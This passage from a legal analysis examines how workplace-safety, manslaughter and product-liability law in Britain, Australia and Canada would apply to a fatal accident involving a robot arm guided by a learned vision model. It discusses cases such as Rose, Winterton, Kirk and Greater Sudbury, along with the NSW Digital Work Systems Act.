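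### Negligent ignorance

A director, manager or engineer can be charged personally with gross negligence manslaughter, which in England and Wales carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. This offence comes from court decisions, not from either Act, and its test of foreseeability is much narrower.

Honey Rose, an optometrist, gave a boy of seven a routine eye examination in 2012 and failed to look properly at the back of his eyes. A proper look would have revealed signs of fluid building up in his brain. He died five months later, and a jury convicted her of manslaughter. In *Rose v Regina* (2017) the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. It set out five things that prosecutors must prove:

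1. The defendant owed the victim a duty of care.
2. The defendant negligently breached it.
3. It was reasonably foreseeable that the breach gave rise to a serious and obvious risk of death.
4. The breach caused the death.
5. The defendant's conduct was so exceptionally bad that it deserved criminal punishment.

The main issue in the appeal was whether death was foreseeable. The trial judge had let the jury consider what Rose would have known if she had done the examination properly. The Court of Appeal held that jurors must judge the risk on the knowledge available when the duty was breached, not on what a proper examination would have shown. The boy had no symptoms that pointed to a fatal illness, and the mere possibility that an examination might reveal something life-threatening was not an obvious risk of death. The court worried that, otherwise, any professional who carelessly skipped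 a routine test could be guilty of manslaughter if the patient turned out to have a fatal condition.

This applies to factories as well as clinics, since the law does not distinguish between medical and workplace manslaughter (2 Hare Court, 2017). The result is uncomfortable when a machine has not been tested. Suppose that the developer's model misses 40% of crouching people. An engineer who tests for this, sees the result and ships the model anyway has ignored an obvious risk of death. An engineer who carelessly leaves out the test knows only that the model misses one person in 1,000 overall. The careless engineer is in a much better position under *Rose*, although the danger to the technician is the same. Mullock's term for this problem is "negligent ignorance" (*Gross Negligence (Medical) Manslaughter and the Puzzling Implications of Negligent Ignorance*, 2018).

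Later cases show how far the protection goes. In 2016 a 15-year-old girl, Megan Lee, ordered a takeaway meal online, and her friend typed "nuts, prawns" in the comments box. The meal contained peanut protein, and Megan died. In *Mohammed Abdul Kuddus v The Queen* (2019), the Court of Appeal also quashed the manslaughter conviction of the restaurant's owner, who had cooked part of the meal. The restaurant had no proper system for handling allergies, but there was no evidence that anyone had told him about the comment on this order. He had already admitted a safety offence under the 1974 Act, for which he received five months in prison.

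In *Winterton v R* (2018), by contrast, the Court of Appeal upheld a building-site manager's conviction and four-year sentence. His contractor had dug a trench two metres deep with vertical, unsupported sides in loose ground, and it collapsed and killed a labourer, Shane Wilkinson. The manager, Andrew Winterton, argued that he had never seen the trench in a dangerous state and that, after *Rose*, he could not be convicted merely because he should have. But he visited the site daily, and the danger was obvious without a test or an inspection. There was also evidence that he knew of it or had shut his eyes to it.

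The expert at Winterton's trial said that the collapse was foreseeable but its timing was not, and the judges agreed that it was a question of "when" and not "if". That reasoning could matter for machines that learn, because a warehouse manager who has read the developer's report also knows that a miss will come, but not when. The comparison with the trench is imperfect, because not every miss would kill. Still, a manager who knew the miss rate and sent people within reach of a heavy arm would look more like Winterton than Rose.

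It is less clear whether *Rose* protects companies. The 2007 Act does not say that the risk of death must be obvious. Jurors must consider how seriously the organisation broke safety law and how much risk of death that created, and they may consider whether attitudes and accepted practices in the organisation encouraged the failure. A decision by senior managers to sell or use a safety system without testing it could therefore be the gross breach, whatever the test would have shown. But a defence lawyer could point out that, according to the Act's explanatory notes, the definition of "gross" reflects the threshold for individual manslaughter. The notes also rule out liability where management provided reasonable safeguards and somebody died anyway.

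### Duties on designers, manufacturers and installers

Section 6 of the 1974 Act applies to anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article for use at work. So far as is reasonably practicable, they must make sure that it is safe while people are setting, using, cleaning or maintaining it. They must arrange the necessary testing, give buyers adequate safety information, and update that information when a serious new risk comes to light. Designers and manufacturers must also do any research needed to discover risks and, so far as is reasonably practicable, remove or reduce them, which makes it harder for them to benefit from ignorance of a risk. An installer must make sure that nothing about the installation makes the article unsafe.

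An engineer who skipped the test with crouching people might escape a manslaughter charge because of *Rose*, but the company might have committed an offence under section 6 by skipping it. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further for self-driving vehicles by making it a crime to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, but there is no equivalent offence for factory robots.

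Two provisions limit the duties in section 6. A company need not repeat somebody else's tests if it is reasonable to rely on the results. The law also disregards a danger that arises only in circumstances which "could not reasonably be foreseen". This express foreseeability defence, which sections 2 and 3 lack, would be the main point of dispute in a prosecution over a learned controller. The quoted words refer to the circumstances in which the danger arises. A technician crouching to pick up spilled goods is easily foreseeable, even if the model's response is not, so the defence ought to fail in the palletising example. No reported decision seems to have tested this reading on a machine that learned.

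Prosecutors can also use section 3 against companies that install or service machines, because the victim is usually somebody else's employee or a member of the public. One judgment published by The National Archives concerns a person who died at a pair of electric gates. The prosecution relied on the death as evidence of risk, but also alleged that the companies had breached European and British standards and codes of practice. A prosecutor in the palletising case would probably also allege a breach of the international standard for industrial robots.

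### Who pays the family

A British employee's family can sue the employer, since Britain has no equivalent of the American compensation bar. Employers must carry insurance for such claims. But breaking the general duties in the 1974 Act does not by itself entitle anyone to damages, and since 2013 the same has been true of most safety regulations, so the family normally has to prove negligence.

The warehouse company would argue that it was not negligent because it had bought a modern arm from specialists and followed their manual. A similar argument succeeded in *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), where a chip flew off a badly made tool into a worker's eye. The employer had bought the tool from a reputable supplier, and the House of Lords held that it was not liable for the maker's carelessness. Parliament reversed this result in the Employers' Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969.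 If a defect in work equipment injures an employee, and the defect is wholly or partly a third party's fault, the law treats the injury as also caused by the employer's negligence. The family does not have to identify the third party.

This helps the technician's family, who could sue the warehouse company, which is nearby and insured. The company would then have to recover the money from whichever supplier was at fault, and would bear the risk if the developer were bankrupt or abroad. The Michigan ruling over Robert Williams's death left the loss with the manufacturer instead.

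The 1969 Act still requires a defect and somebody's fault. If the developer had tested the model as carefully as anyone could, there might be no fault to attribute to the employer. The family might then turn to the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability for defective products. Despite its name, the Act covers anyone a defective product kills or injures, including workers. A product is defective if it is less safe than "persons generally are entitled to expect". People are probably entitled to expect that an arm sold as safe to approach will not crush a technician who approaches it as the manual allows.

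The 1987 Act includes a development risk defence, but the English decision in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001) limits it considerably. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when doctors knew that some blood was infected but could not tell which bags. The judge held that the defence was not available once the risk was known, even though nobody could have found the defect in a particular bag. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer that knows vision models sometimes miss people could not use the defence just because it had not foreseen this particular mistake. Later judges have been more willing to consider whether a risk was avoidable when deciding if a product is defective, so the manufacturer could still argue that the machine was not defective.

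The Act's biggest gap concerns software, because the Act covers goods and a trained model delivered over the internet may not count. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms, described the Act as "no longer fit for purpose" in the *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) for its current review. The Law Commission's *Product liability* lists the provisional proposals it published in October 2026. The definition of a product would include software and AI systems, however the supplier delivers them. A court could presume a defect where proof is exceptionally difficult, unless the defendant disproved it. The ten-year limit on claims would start again after the producer substantially modified a product, and would rise to 25 years for harm that takes a long time to appear.

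The presumption would help families most when nobody can explain a model's error. But the Commission proposes to keep the existing defences, with changes for digital products. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the Commission is considering how the development risk defence should work for software that its maker can keep updating. It is hard to see why only the knowledge available on the day of sale should count if the developer can correct a fault months later.

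The consultation closes on 14 January 2027 and the final report is due late that year, so any new Act is some way off. Northern Ireland will probably change sooner, because it must adopt the European Union's new product liability rules by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*.

### The palletising example under British law

A court would very probably convict the employer under section 2 of the 1974 Act. The technician was within reach of a powered arm that depended on one camera, which is a material risk, and the company would struggle to prove that a light curtain was not reasonably practicable. It may also have broken the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998, which require effective measures to keep people away from dangerous parts of machinery or to stop the parts before anyone reaches them. Employers must fit guards as far as is "practicable",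 which is stricter than "reasonably practicable" and leaves less room for arguments about cost.

Corporate manslaughter is much less likely. The company trained its staff, followed a specialist's manual and had three months without trouble, so a jury would probably not think that its conduct fell far below what could be expected. The case would change if senior managers had heard about near misses and decided against a fence because it would slow the line, which is closer to what happened at Deco-Pak. A director who made that decision could be prosecuted for neglect under section 37 of the 1974 Act, or for manslaughter if the risk of death was already obvious. The shift supervisor, who followed the manual and knew of no fault, should be safe from a manslaughter charge. In the civil case, the employer's insurer would pay the family if they proved either that the model was defective and a supplier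 was at fault, or that the employer had been careless.

The integrator is the other obvious defendant. It designed a line without a fence, wrote a manual that allowed people to enter, and ran 500 tests in which nobody crouched, although workers ordinarily have to clear up spilled goods. Prosecutors could charge it under section 6 for inadequate testing and unsafe design, or under section 3. The 500 clean runs would help it resist a manslaughter charge, since they suggest it took some care and knew of no obvious danger. They would not help much under section 6, because prosecutors could ask why it hadn't tested a common posture. The family could sue it for negligence and, as the producer of the finished line, under the 1987 Act.

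The criminal case against the manufacturer depends mainly on whether it reasonably relied on the developer's tests. It sold an arm with the model inside, so the duties in section 6 apply to it. If it read the developer's report, it knew about the rate of one miss in 1,000 and should have told buyers not to use the camera as the only safeguard. If it gave that warning clearly and the integrator ignored it, the manufacturer has a good defence. If it never asked what kinds of people were in the test pictures, its reliance looks less reasonable. Its civil position is worse, because the 1987 Act makes it liable for a defective component that someone else supplied. If the manufacturer is abroad, the family can sue the company that imported the arm into the United Kingdom.

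The developer's position is the least certain. Section 6 covers components of machinery, but a court would have to decide whether trained weights are an "article". In Michigan, Judge Jarbou treated a control program as a component, under a differently worded statute. That question would not arise under section 3, which applies to the way a business is run, but prosecutors would have to show that the developer's work in training the model exposed the technician to the risk. Prosecution would also be difficult in practice if the developer had no staff or assets in Britain. *Rose* would protect the developer's individual engineers the most, but they would lose that protection if their files contained a test showing that the model missed crouching people.

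In a negligence claim, the outcome would depend largely on what kind of model the developer had sold. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, published a statement on how existing English law applies to harm from AI. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes the statement as useful but non-binding guidance. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*, the taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. The palletising developer trained its model specifically to tell people from cartons, so it could hardly call the model's use beside a robot arm unforeseeable. If the integrator had instead adapted a general-purpose vision model, the original developer would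 probably escape liability, leaving the integrator with most of the blame.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticised developers' freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, because those businesses are often less able to find the risks. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) suggested a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. That committee was mainly concerned with the most capable general models, and a duty limited to those might not cover a small company that trains cameras to recognise cartons. Parliament could bring such a company under section 6 with a much smaller change, by amending the definition of an article to include a trained model.

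## Australia: duties on employers, directors and designers

On 29 July 2026 a magistrate in Caboolture, Queensland, fined the food-packaging manufacturer Multisteps A$125,000 over a robotic arm that had started moving again with a worker in its way. The arm knocked the worker over and pressed down, breaking three ribs. According to OWHSP, Queensland's workplace-safety prosecutor, the company had no procedure for isolating the arm and no safeguards to bring it to a safe state before anyone went near it. Multisteps pleaded guilty. The fine was about 8% of the A$1.5 million maximum, and the magistrate did not record a conviction.

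The worker survived with broken ribs, but the charge could have been the same if the arm had missed. The offence is breaching a safety duty in a way that exposes someone to a risk of death or serious injury. The injury was evidence of that risk, but the prosecutor did not have to prove that anyone was hurt. By contrast, Regina Elsea's employer in Alabama committed a federal crime only because she died.

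Nothing suggests that the Multisteps arm had a learned controller. But an offence based on risk suits learned machines, because a prosecutor need not wait for the machine to make an unforeseen mistake. In the palletising example, Queensland could in principle have charged the warehouse company during the three months without incident, if it could prove that technicians worked within reach of a powered arm with only a camera to protect them.

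### The model Act and its offences

Australian states and territories make their own safety laws, but all except Victoria have enacted a version of the same model Act, first published in 2011. Safe Work Australia, the national policy body that maintains the model, says amendments to it have no effect until a parliament adopts them, so the versions now differ. Victoria's older Act imposes broadly similar duties.

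The primary duty under the model Act falls on any "person conducting a business or undertaking", which includes companies, sole traders and public bodies. Each must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the safety of workers they engage and of workers whose activities they influence or direct. They must also avoid putting other people at risk. Several businesses can owe the same duty at once, and none can use a contract to avoid it. The warehouse company therefore cannot defend itself by showing that its agreement with the integrator made the integrator responsible for safety.

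Section 18 defines "reasonably practicable" as what could reasonably have been done at the time, and lists what a court must weigh:

- how likely the risk was to occur
- how much harm it could do
- what the person knew, or ought reasonably to have known, about the risk and the ways of reducing it
- whether suitable precautions were available
- the cost, considered last, including whether it was grossly disproportionate to the risk

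The phrase "ought reasonably to have known" makes it hard for an employer to benefit from not asking. If the developer had measured a miss rate of one in 1,000 and would have disclosed it if asked, a court could treat the warehouse company as knowing it. The precautions a company ought to know about also improve, so a company that changes nothing can fall behind, and might one day break the law by failing to install a learned machine. *Is AI raising the bar on your WHS obligations*, a commentary by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes a safety alert that Queensland's mining regulator issued after a serious incident with a shuttle car in a coal mine. The regulator told mine managers to evaluate extra controls, particularly AI or infrared cameras.

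In Australia the prosecutor must prove that the defendant failed to do all that was reasonably practicable, and must say what it should have done, whereas in Britain the defendant must prove that it did all that was reasonably practicable. The leading Australian case is *Kirk v Industrial Court of New South Wales* (2010), about a farm manager who died when an all-terrain vehicle overturned on a steep slope. The High Court, Australia's highest court, quashed the convictions of the farm's owner and director, partly because the charges had not identified the measures the defendants had failed to take. The House of Lords had reached nearly the opposite result in the case about Shaun Riley's dumper truck.

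Under this rule, a prosecutor who charged the company over the technician's death and alleged that it should have used a better model would have to prove that one existed and that the company could have got it. It would be much easier to allege that the company should have installed a light curtain or required staff to cut the power, as the prosecutor effectively did against Multisteps.

An employer with good general systems may still be in breach if it missed a precaution of that kind. *Key takeaways for employers from recent work health and safety cases* (Smeaton, Sharp and Head, 2026) describes a ruling in which the District Court of Queensland found a construction company in breach despite its comprehensive safety systems and policies.

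The maximum fine for a company depends on the state and how serious the breach was, as Safe Work Australia's *Jurisdictional Comparison Table* (2026) shows. The figures below are for August 2026.

| Offence | What the prosecutor proves | Queensland | New South Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 3 | Breach of a safety duty | A$500,000 | A$779,145 |
| Category 2 | A breach that exposed someone to a risk of death or serious injury | A$1.5 million | A$2.3 million |
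| Category 1 | Such exposure, with recklessness or serious negligence | A$3 million | A$11.6 million |
| Industrial manslaughter | A death, with the necessary fault | A$10 million | A$20 million |

Multisteps admitted a Category 2 offence. Individuals can also go to prison for a Category 1 offence or for industrial manslaughter.

### What a director must do before and after buying the machine

Section 27 of Australia's model Act gives every officer of a company a personal duty to exercise due diligence, whereas in Canada due diligence is a defence. Officers include directors and others who take part in decisions affecting the whole business or a large part of it. A court can convict an officer even if nobody has been hurt and the company has not been convicted. Officers must take reasonable steps in six areas, and a director who approved the purchase of the palletising arm would need to act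 on each.

The director must first acquire up-to-date knowledge of safety matters. This would mean knowing that a vision model can fail on people who look different from those in its training pictures, and keeping up with official guidance, but not learning how a developer adjusts the model's weights. Safe Work Australia issued guidance on AI at work in 2026. FoodProcessing, a trade magazine that a packaging company's managers might well read, covered it that July in *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace*.

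Officers must also understand what the business does and the hazards involved. The relevant facts here are that the line has no fence and that technicians enter it while the arm has power. A director could learn both on a short visit to the warehouse or from the integrator's manual.

Third, the company must have, and use, suitable resources and processes for reducing risks. The director would have to make sure that there was money for a light curtain and enough time to clear jams safely. If the business case for the arm was based on staff clearing jams without stopping the line, a rule about cutting the power would conflict with the production target from the first day.

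The fourth element is that the company must have a process for receiving information about incidents, hazards and risks, considering it, and responding in good time. This includes information about near misses, and a log that nobody reads would not meet the requirement. Safe Work Australia also advises businesses to review their precautions before a software update that is likely to bring new risks, but a supplier may send an update without being asked. Retraining can change a model's mistakes in any situation, so three months of safe operation with the old weights would be weak evidence that the new ones are safe. A careful director would want the supply contract to require notice of every new version, along with its test results.

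Fifth, officers must ensure that the company has, and follows, processes for complying with its other duties under the Act. Those duties include reporting serious incidents to the regulator, training staff, and consulting both the workers and the other businesses involved. Consulting workers matters here because the technicians who clear jams every day may be the only people in any of the four companies who know how often they crouch.

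Finally, the director must verify that these resources and processes exist and that people use them. HSF Kramer asks how an officer could do this for an AI system that traditional methods may not be able to audit. For example, the arm passed 500 of the integrator's tests in a row, but it would have about a 5% chance of doing so even if its true miss rate were 0.6%, or about one in 167. So the record rules out only miss rates above that, at the conventional 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the integrator would need about 30,000 tests without a miss, with people crouching in them as often as technicians really do.

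Few directors would pay for that, and most would not have to. They must verify the company's precautions, and anyone can check a light curtain, for example, by breaking its beam. Verification becomes difficult when the model is the company's only safeguard, which is a good reason for a director not to allow that arrangement.

Directors often rely on specialists, and Australian courts accept this up to a point. In *Baiada Poultry v The Queen* (2012), the High Court overturned a poultry company's conviction over a forklift accident that killed a contractor's worker, because a jury might have decided that hiring experienced contractors was all the company could reasonably do. The warehouse company would make the same argument about the integrator. The argument would be stronger for a mistake in the training images, which only a specialist could find, than for a missing fence.

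Courts have fined directors after automated equipment injured workers, though the fines can be small. In Victoria, which has its own rule on officers' liability, Timberwood Panels and its director pleaded guilty after a robotic hoist injured a worker in 2019. Their fines totalled A$60,000, according to QSolutions Group, a consultancy.

### Upstream duties and the developer

Sections 22 to 26 of the model Act impose duties on businesses that design, manufacture, import, supply or install "plant" (machinery and equipment). Each must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the plant is without risks to people who use it at work for its intended purpose, or who carry out reasonably foreseeable activities such as cleaning and maintenance. As under section 6 of the British Act, the duty can apply even if the model's mistake was unforeseeable, provided the technician's crouching was reasonably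 foreseeable.

Designers and manufacturers must carry out whatever calculations, analysis and testing this requires, or arrange for someone else to do so. Importers and suppliers can instead make sure the testing has already been done. All of them must pass on adequate information about the plant's purpose, the test results and the conditions for using it safely. Installers must install and commission the plant safely.

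In the palletising example, the manufacturer should therefore give the integrator the developer's report, including the model's miss rate, along with the arm, and the integrator should pass the report on to the warehouse company. Each company that received the miss rate would then know of the risk, which would raise the standard of what was reasonably practicable for it. A company that withheld the figure would breach its own duty. If the manufacturer were abroad and hard to prosecute, the importer would still have to ensure that somebody had done the necessary testing.

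Whether these duties bind a developer who supplies only a model depends on the definitions of plant and design. Plant includes any component of a machine and anything fitted or connected to it, and design includes the design of part of the plant. A developer that trained a model specifically to stop a robot arm from hitting people has fairly plainly designed part of that arm. A developer that published a general-purpose vision model, which the integrator then adapted, could more easily argue that it had designed no plant. No reported Australian decision seems to have settled either case.

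Safe Work Australia takes the broad view in its guidance, telling designers of AI and digital technologies that the model laws require them to decide a product's intended use and limitations, identify its hazards, control the risks, and inform the businesses that use it. The guidance does not bind courts, and Safe Work Australia cannot prosecute anyone. According to HSF Kramer, it has also called for clearer definitions of who is responsible when AI contributes to a safety breach that no human intended, which suggests it does not consider the present law entirely clear.

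A prosecutor may be able to charge even a robot company without relying on the upstream duties. In September 2024 a 27-year-old man died at a warehouse of the department store Myer in Ravenhall, Melbourne. He was dealing with a jammed item on a stock-collection robot when its moving parts crushed him, according to The Nightly's *Man killed in workplace accident at Myer distribution facility in Ravenhall* (2024). WorkSafe Victoria announced charges against Myer and the robots' supplier, GeekPlus Australia, in *Department store and robotics supplier charged after warehouse fatality* (2026).

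Myer allegedly failed to guard the entrances to the robots' grid with an interlocked barrier, which cuts the power when opened, and to ensure that the power was locked off before anyone entered. WorkSafe charged GeekPlus as an employer, alleging that it let its own staff enter the live grid and did not supervise them properly. None of the charges concerns how GeekPlus designed the robots or their software. That makes the case simpler to prove, but a conviction would do little to clarify what the designer of a learned machine must do. The first hearing was due on 28 September 2026, and no outcome had been reported by early December.

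### Industrial manslaughter

Two accidents in Queensland in October 2016 led the state to introduce the offence of industrial manslaughter the next year. A 14-tonne concrete wall crushed two construction workers at Eagle Farm racecourse, and a malfunction on a river-rapids ride then killed four people at the Dreamworld theme park (Neilson 2026, *The problems with Australia's industrial manslaughter laws*). In September 2024, Tasmania became the last state to pass such a law, according to Hamilton Locke's *Industrial Manslaughter Offences Now Passed in all Australian States and Territories*.

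The prosecutor must generally prove that a business or a senior officer breached a safety duty, that the breach caused a death, and that the defendant had the degree of fault required by the local Act, which varies considerably. The prison terms below apply to individuals and the fines to companies.

| Place | Required fault | Maximum prison term | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Gross negligence | 25 years | A$20 million |
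| Victoria | Criminal negligence | 25 years | A$20.9 million |
| Queensland | Criminal negligence | 20 years | A$10 million |
| Western Australia | Knowing that the conduct was likely to cause death or serious harm, and disregarding it | 20 years | A$10 million |
| Northern Territory | Recklessness or negligence | Life | A$12.6 million |

Negligence in these offences means a much worse failure than the carelessness that supports a claim for damages. As with corporate manslaughter in Britain, the warehouse company would probably not be convicted unless managers had ignored reports of near misses.

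With that evidence, the result could depend on which state's law applied. In New South Wales a jury would ask how far the company had fallen short of what a reasonable one would do. In Western Australia the prosecutor would also have to prove that the company knew death or serious harm was likely. On the invented figures used for Britain, the model misses one person in 1,000 and one miss in 500 is fatal, so each approach to the arm carries a one in 500,000 chance of death. A defence lawyer would say that nobody could know such an event was likely. The prosecutor would reply that the company sent people in thousands of times a year and should be judged on all those approaches together. The Western Australian offence therefore raises a milder form of the difficulty created by Michigan's requirement that an employer know an injury is certain.

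The first company convicted of industrial manslaughter was Brisbane Auto Recycling, a small scrapyard. In May 2019 a forklift reversed into a worker, Barry Willis, and crushed him against a truck. He died eight days later. The yard had no system for keeping people and vehicles apart, and the driver had no forklift licence. In 2020 a Queensland court fined the company A$3 million and gave its two directors ten-month suspended prison sentences for reckless conduct, a Category 1 offence. Explaining the death required no expert, and the directors ran the yard themselves.

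Convictions remain rare. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a partisan outlet that regards the laws as ineffective, counted six nationwide by May 2026. *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), a statement by the ACTU, the national union federation, cites official data showing that 222 workers died of traumatic injuries in 2025, the most since 2012. These figures make it hard to claim that the laws have visibly reduced deaths, but they don't prove that the laws fail to deter, since several of the laws are recent and cases take years.

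NSW Parliament's briefing paper *Industrial manslaughter laws* explains that supporters of the new offence consider the older ones too weak for grossly negligent breaches that kill. Critics reply that the older offences are sufficient, and that punishing outcomes interferes with a system built on preventing risks. Safe Work Australia did not recommend the new offence to ministers in 2019. The critics' point has some force for machines that learn. Two warehouses could run the same arm with the same model and the same missing fence, and only the one where the arm happened to kill a technician could face a manslaughter charge. But the older offences still cover both warehouses, and the threat of a much larger penalty may persuade a board to check the arm before anyone is hurt. Some states have tried to preserve that threat by banning insurance against safety fines, though HFW's *Understanding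 Industrial Manslaughter Offences* (2024) notes that a company there may still be able to insure its legal costs.

### The New South Wales Digital Work Systems Act

In February 2026 New South Wales became the first Australian state to pass a safety law specifically about AI at work. The Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". Parliament removed "software" from an earlier draft of the definition to meet concerns that it would cover email, according to Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*. The definition is still broad enough to cover the palletising arm, and probably also the ordinary programmed robot that crushed Wanda Holbrook.

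The Act adds to the primary duty a requirement to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the use of digital work systems does not put workers' safety at risk. Mallesons reports that many commentators argue the existing duty already covered this. They seem to be right about robot arms, because the model Act already requires safe machinery, however its controller works. The state's treasurer said the aim was to put the matter "beyond doubt".

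A second duty, in a new section 21A, concerns systems that allocate work. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) requires a business to consider whether such a system leads to excessive workloads, unreasonable performance metrics, excessive surveillance or unlawful discrimination. Parliament had in mind software that sets rosters and delivery targets, and the list does not include a machine striking somebody. But this kind of software could still contribute to such an accident. If the warehouse's software timed every stoppage and ranked technicians by how quickly they cleared jams, they would have a reason to go in without cutting the power.

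The most disputed change concerns union officials who hold a safety entry permit. They may already enter a workplace to look into a suspected breach and inspect any relevant work system, including a digital one. Under the new Act, they could also require the business to give them "reasonable assistance" to access and inspect it, with between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. Without that help, an official looking at the arm's computer would see nothing useful, but an engineer could open the error log and show how often the arm had failed to stop. Once the official had told the managers about a near miss, they could no longer claim to be unaware of it.

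Employers worry that officials might also see commercially sensitive information. *New Digital Work Systems Laws* (Greenwood, 2026), written for the employers' association Business NSW, gives the example of builders who run their whole business through one online portal. An official looking into how the portal allocates work might learn the builder's profit margin on wages, or that an expensive concrete pour is due the next morning, a fact valuable to a union planning a strike. Global Workplace Insider's *NSW Parliament passes Digital Work Systems Bill* (2026) raises a similar concern about wage negotiations, and advises companies to be ready to identify confidential legal advice stored in the same systems.

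Sophie Cotsis, the minister responsible, acknowledged the concerns about private information but said managers who hand tasks to an algorithm must answer for the harm. The secretary of Unions NSW, Mark Morey, called the business lobby's claims "hyperbolic" and said responsible companies had nothing to fear, according to OHS Reps' *NSW Passes Digital Work Systems Act 2026*. Parliament partly addressed the objection by adding the notice period, excusing businesses from giving assistance that would break another law, and making the new power subject to guidelines from the state's regulator. Those guidelines could address most of Greenwood's concern by limiting inspections to the records of the machine under suspicion.

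Almost none of this seems to have been in force by early December 2026. The Act received assent on 18 February, but only the provisions for preparing the guidelines started then, according to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*. The rest, including both new duties, cannot start until at least a month after the regulator publishes the guidelines. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* describes two rounds of targeted consultation, then a public consultation of four to six weeks. The regulator does not appear to have published the final version.

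The Act may not last long in its present form. The state's opposition parties have promised to repeal the changes if they win the next election, due in March 2027. The minister must also review the changes if the national model laws come to cover the same matters. That became somewhat more likely in October 2026, when an official review of the model laws called for a national strategy on AI at work.

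## A road-works death in Canada: due diligence and control over the machine

Due diligence is a positive duty for Australian directors, but in Canada it is usually a defence for a company that has broken a safety rule. The question in the leading recent case was how much it matters that the accused did not control the work. Any company that buys a machine with a learned controller it cannot inspect may have to answer the same question.

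In 2015 the City of Greater Sudbury, in Ontario, hired the contractor Interpaving to repair a water main and repave the streets. That September an Interpaving employee reversed a road grader, a heavy machine for levelling surfaces, through an intersection and killed a pedestrian. She was Cécile Paquette, according to the Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *R. v. Greater Sudbury (City)* (2024). The case did not involve a robot or the death of a worker. Ontario's construction regulations required a fence at least 1.8 metres high between the works and the public, and a signaller to help the driver, but the site had neither.

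A court convicted Interpaving. Prosecutors also charged the city, although its contract gave Interpaving control of the whole project, including safety. The city's inspectors checked the quality of the work but did not direct it. The city argued that it was therefore not an "employer" on the project and could not have broken an employer's duties.

### Two readings of control

Ontario's Occupational Health and Safety Act requires an employer to ensure that the measures in the regulations "are carried out in the workplace". It defines an employer as anyone who employs workers or contracts for their services. In *R. v. Greater Sudbury (City)* (2023), the judges of the Supreme Court of Canada disagreed about whether a prosecutor must also prove that the employer controlled the work.

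Justice Sheilah Martin, writing for four judges, held that control matters only when the accused tries to prove due diligence. The legislature had left control out of the definition of an employer, and she would not add it. It had deliberately given several companies the same duty so that one may catch what another misses, which Canadian judges call a "belt and braces" approach. Martin also reasoned that a company knows better than a prosecutor how much control it had, and that if prosecutors had to prove control, every company on a site would blame another that had more.

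Justices Malcolm Rowe and Michelle O'Bonsawin, joined by a third judge, thought that a safety rule applies to an employer only if it relates to work the employer controlled and performed through its workers. In their view, a roofing company must put up the barrier that the regulations require at the edge of a roof, but a company painting the walls indoors need not. They gave the example of a caterer serving food on a building site near a crane that lacks a required safety switch. On Martin's reading, they argued, prosecutors could charge the caterer, who would then have to pay lawyers to prove a defence. Martin replied that the caterer's workplace probably would not cover the whole site.

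Justice Suzanne Côté also dissented and would have restored the city's acquittal. She warned that owners would stop sending inspectors if an inspector's presence could make them liable. Martin answered that inspections help an owner prove due diligence. South Korea's Supreme Court later reasoned much as Côté had when it overturned the power company's conviction over the transformer explosion.

The Supreme Court split four to four after a judge resigned before the ruling, and the tie meant that the city's appeal failed, as OHS Canada explains. This left in place a 2021 decision by Ontario's Court of Appeal, which had treated the city as an employer simply because it employed the inspectors. Prosecutors in Ontario therefore do not have to prove control, but courts in other provinces have no binding answer from the Supreme Court.

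The disagreement would matter little to the warehouse company in the palletising example, because its own technicians worked on the line. It would matter more to a retailer that paid a logistics firm to run the warehouse. On Martin's reading, the retailer has contracted for the services of workers there and may need to prove due diligence. On Rowe and O'Bonsawin's reading, the retailer would be liable only if it controlled the relevant work.

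A developer's liability is harder to predict. In the closest precedent, Remisz, an engineering firm in Ottawa, produced two drawings for a bridge project in Sudbury, hundreds of kilometres away. The engineers on site filed the drawings without reviewing them and built something very different, which collapsed in 2004. A trial judge acquitted Remisz because it had no control over the workplace. Côté approved of that decision, but Martin listed it among the decisions courts should no longer follow.

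Like Remisz, a developer does its work far away and months earlier, but the arm runs on the developer's weights, whereas the bridge differed from Remisz's drawings. Even Martin's test depends on whether a company has workers or contractors at the workplace, so a developer that had nobody in the warehouse might escape liability on either reading. But Ontario's Act imposes a separate duty on companies that supply machines under a rental or lease, which could cover a manufacturer that offers its arm by subscription.

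### What the accused must prove

The defence comes from *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie* (1978), which also concerned a city and its contractor. The city had hired a company to dispose of its refuse, and the refuse polluted a creek and a river. Until then, Canadian courts had tended either to require proof of a guilty mind or to allow no excuse. The Supreme Court created a category between the two, strict liability, in which the accused can avoid conviction by proving due diligence on the balance of probabilities. Ontario's safety Act has a version of this defence that requires "every precaution reasonable in the circumstances".

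To decide what was reasonable, judges often use a list from *R. v. Gonder* (1981), a Yukon case:

- how serious the potential harm was
- how likely it was
- what alternatives the accused had
- what knowledge or skill a court would expect of the accused
- how far the causes lay beyond the accused's control

A longer list in *R. v. Commander Business Furniture* (1992), an Ontario pollution case, includes industry practice, which that list omits. Following common practice helps the accused but is not conclusive, since a whole industry can be careless.

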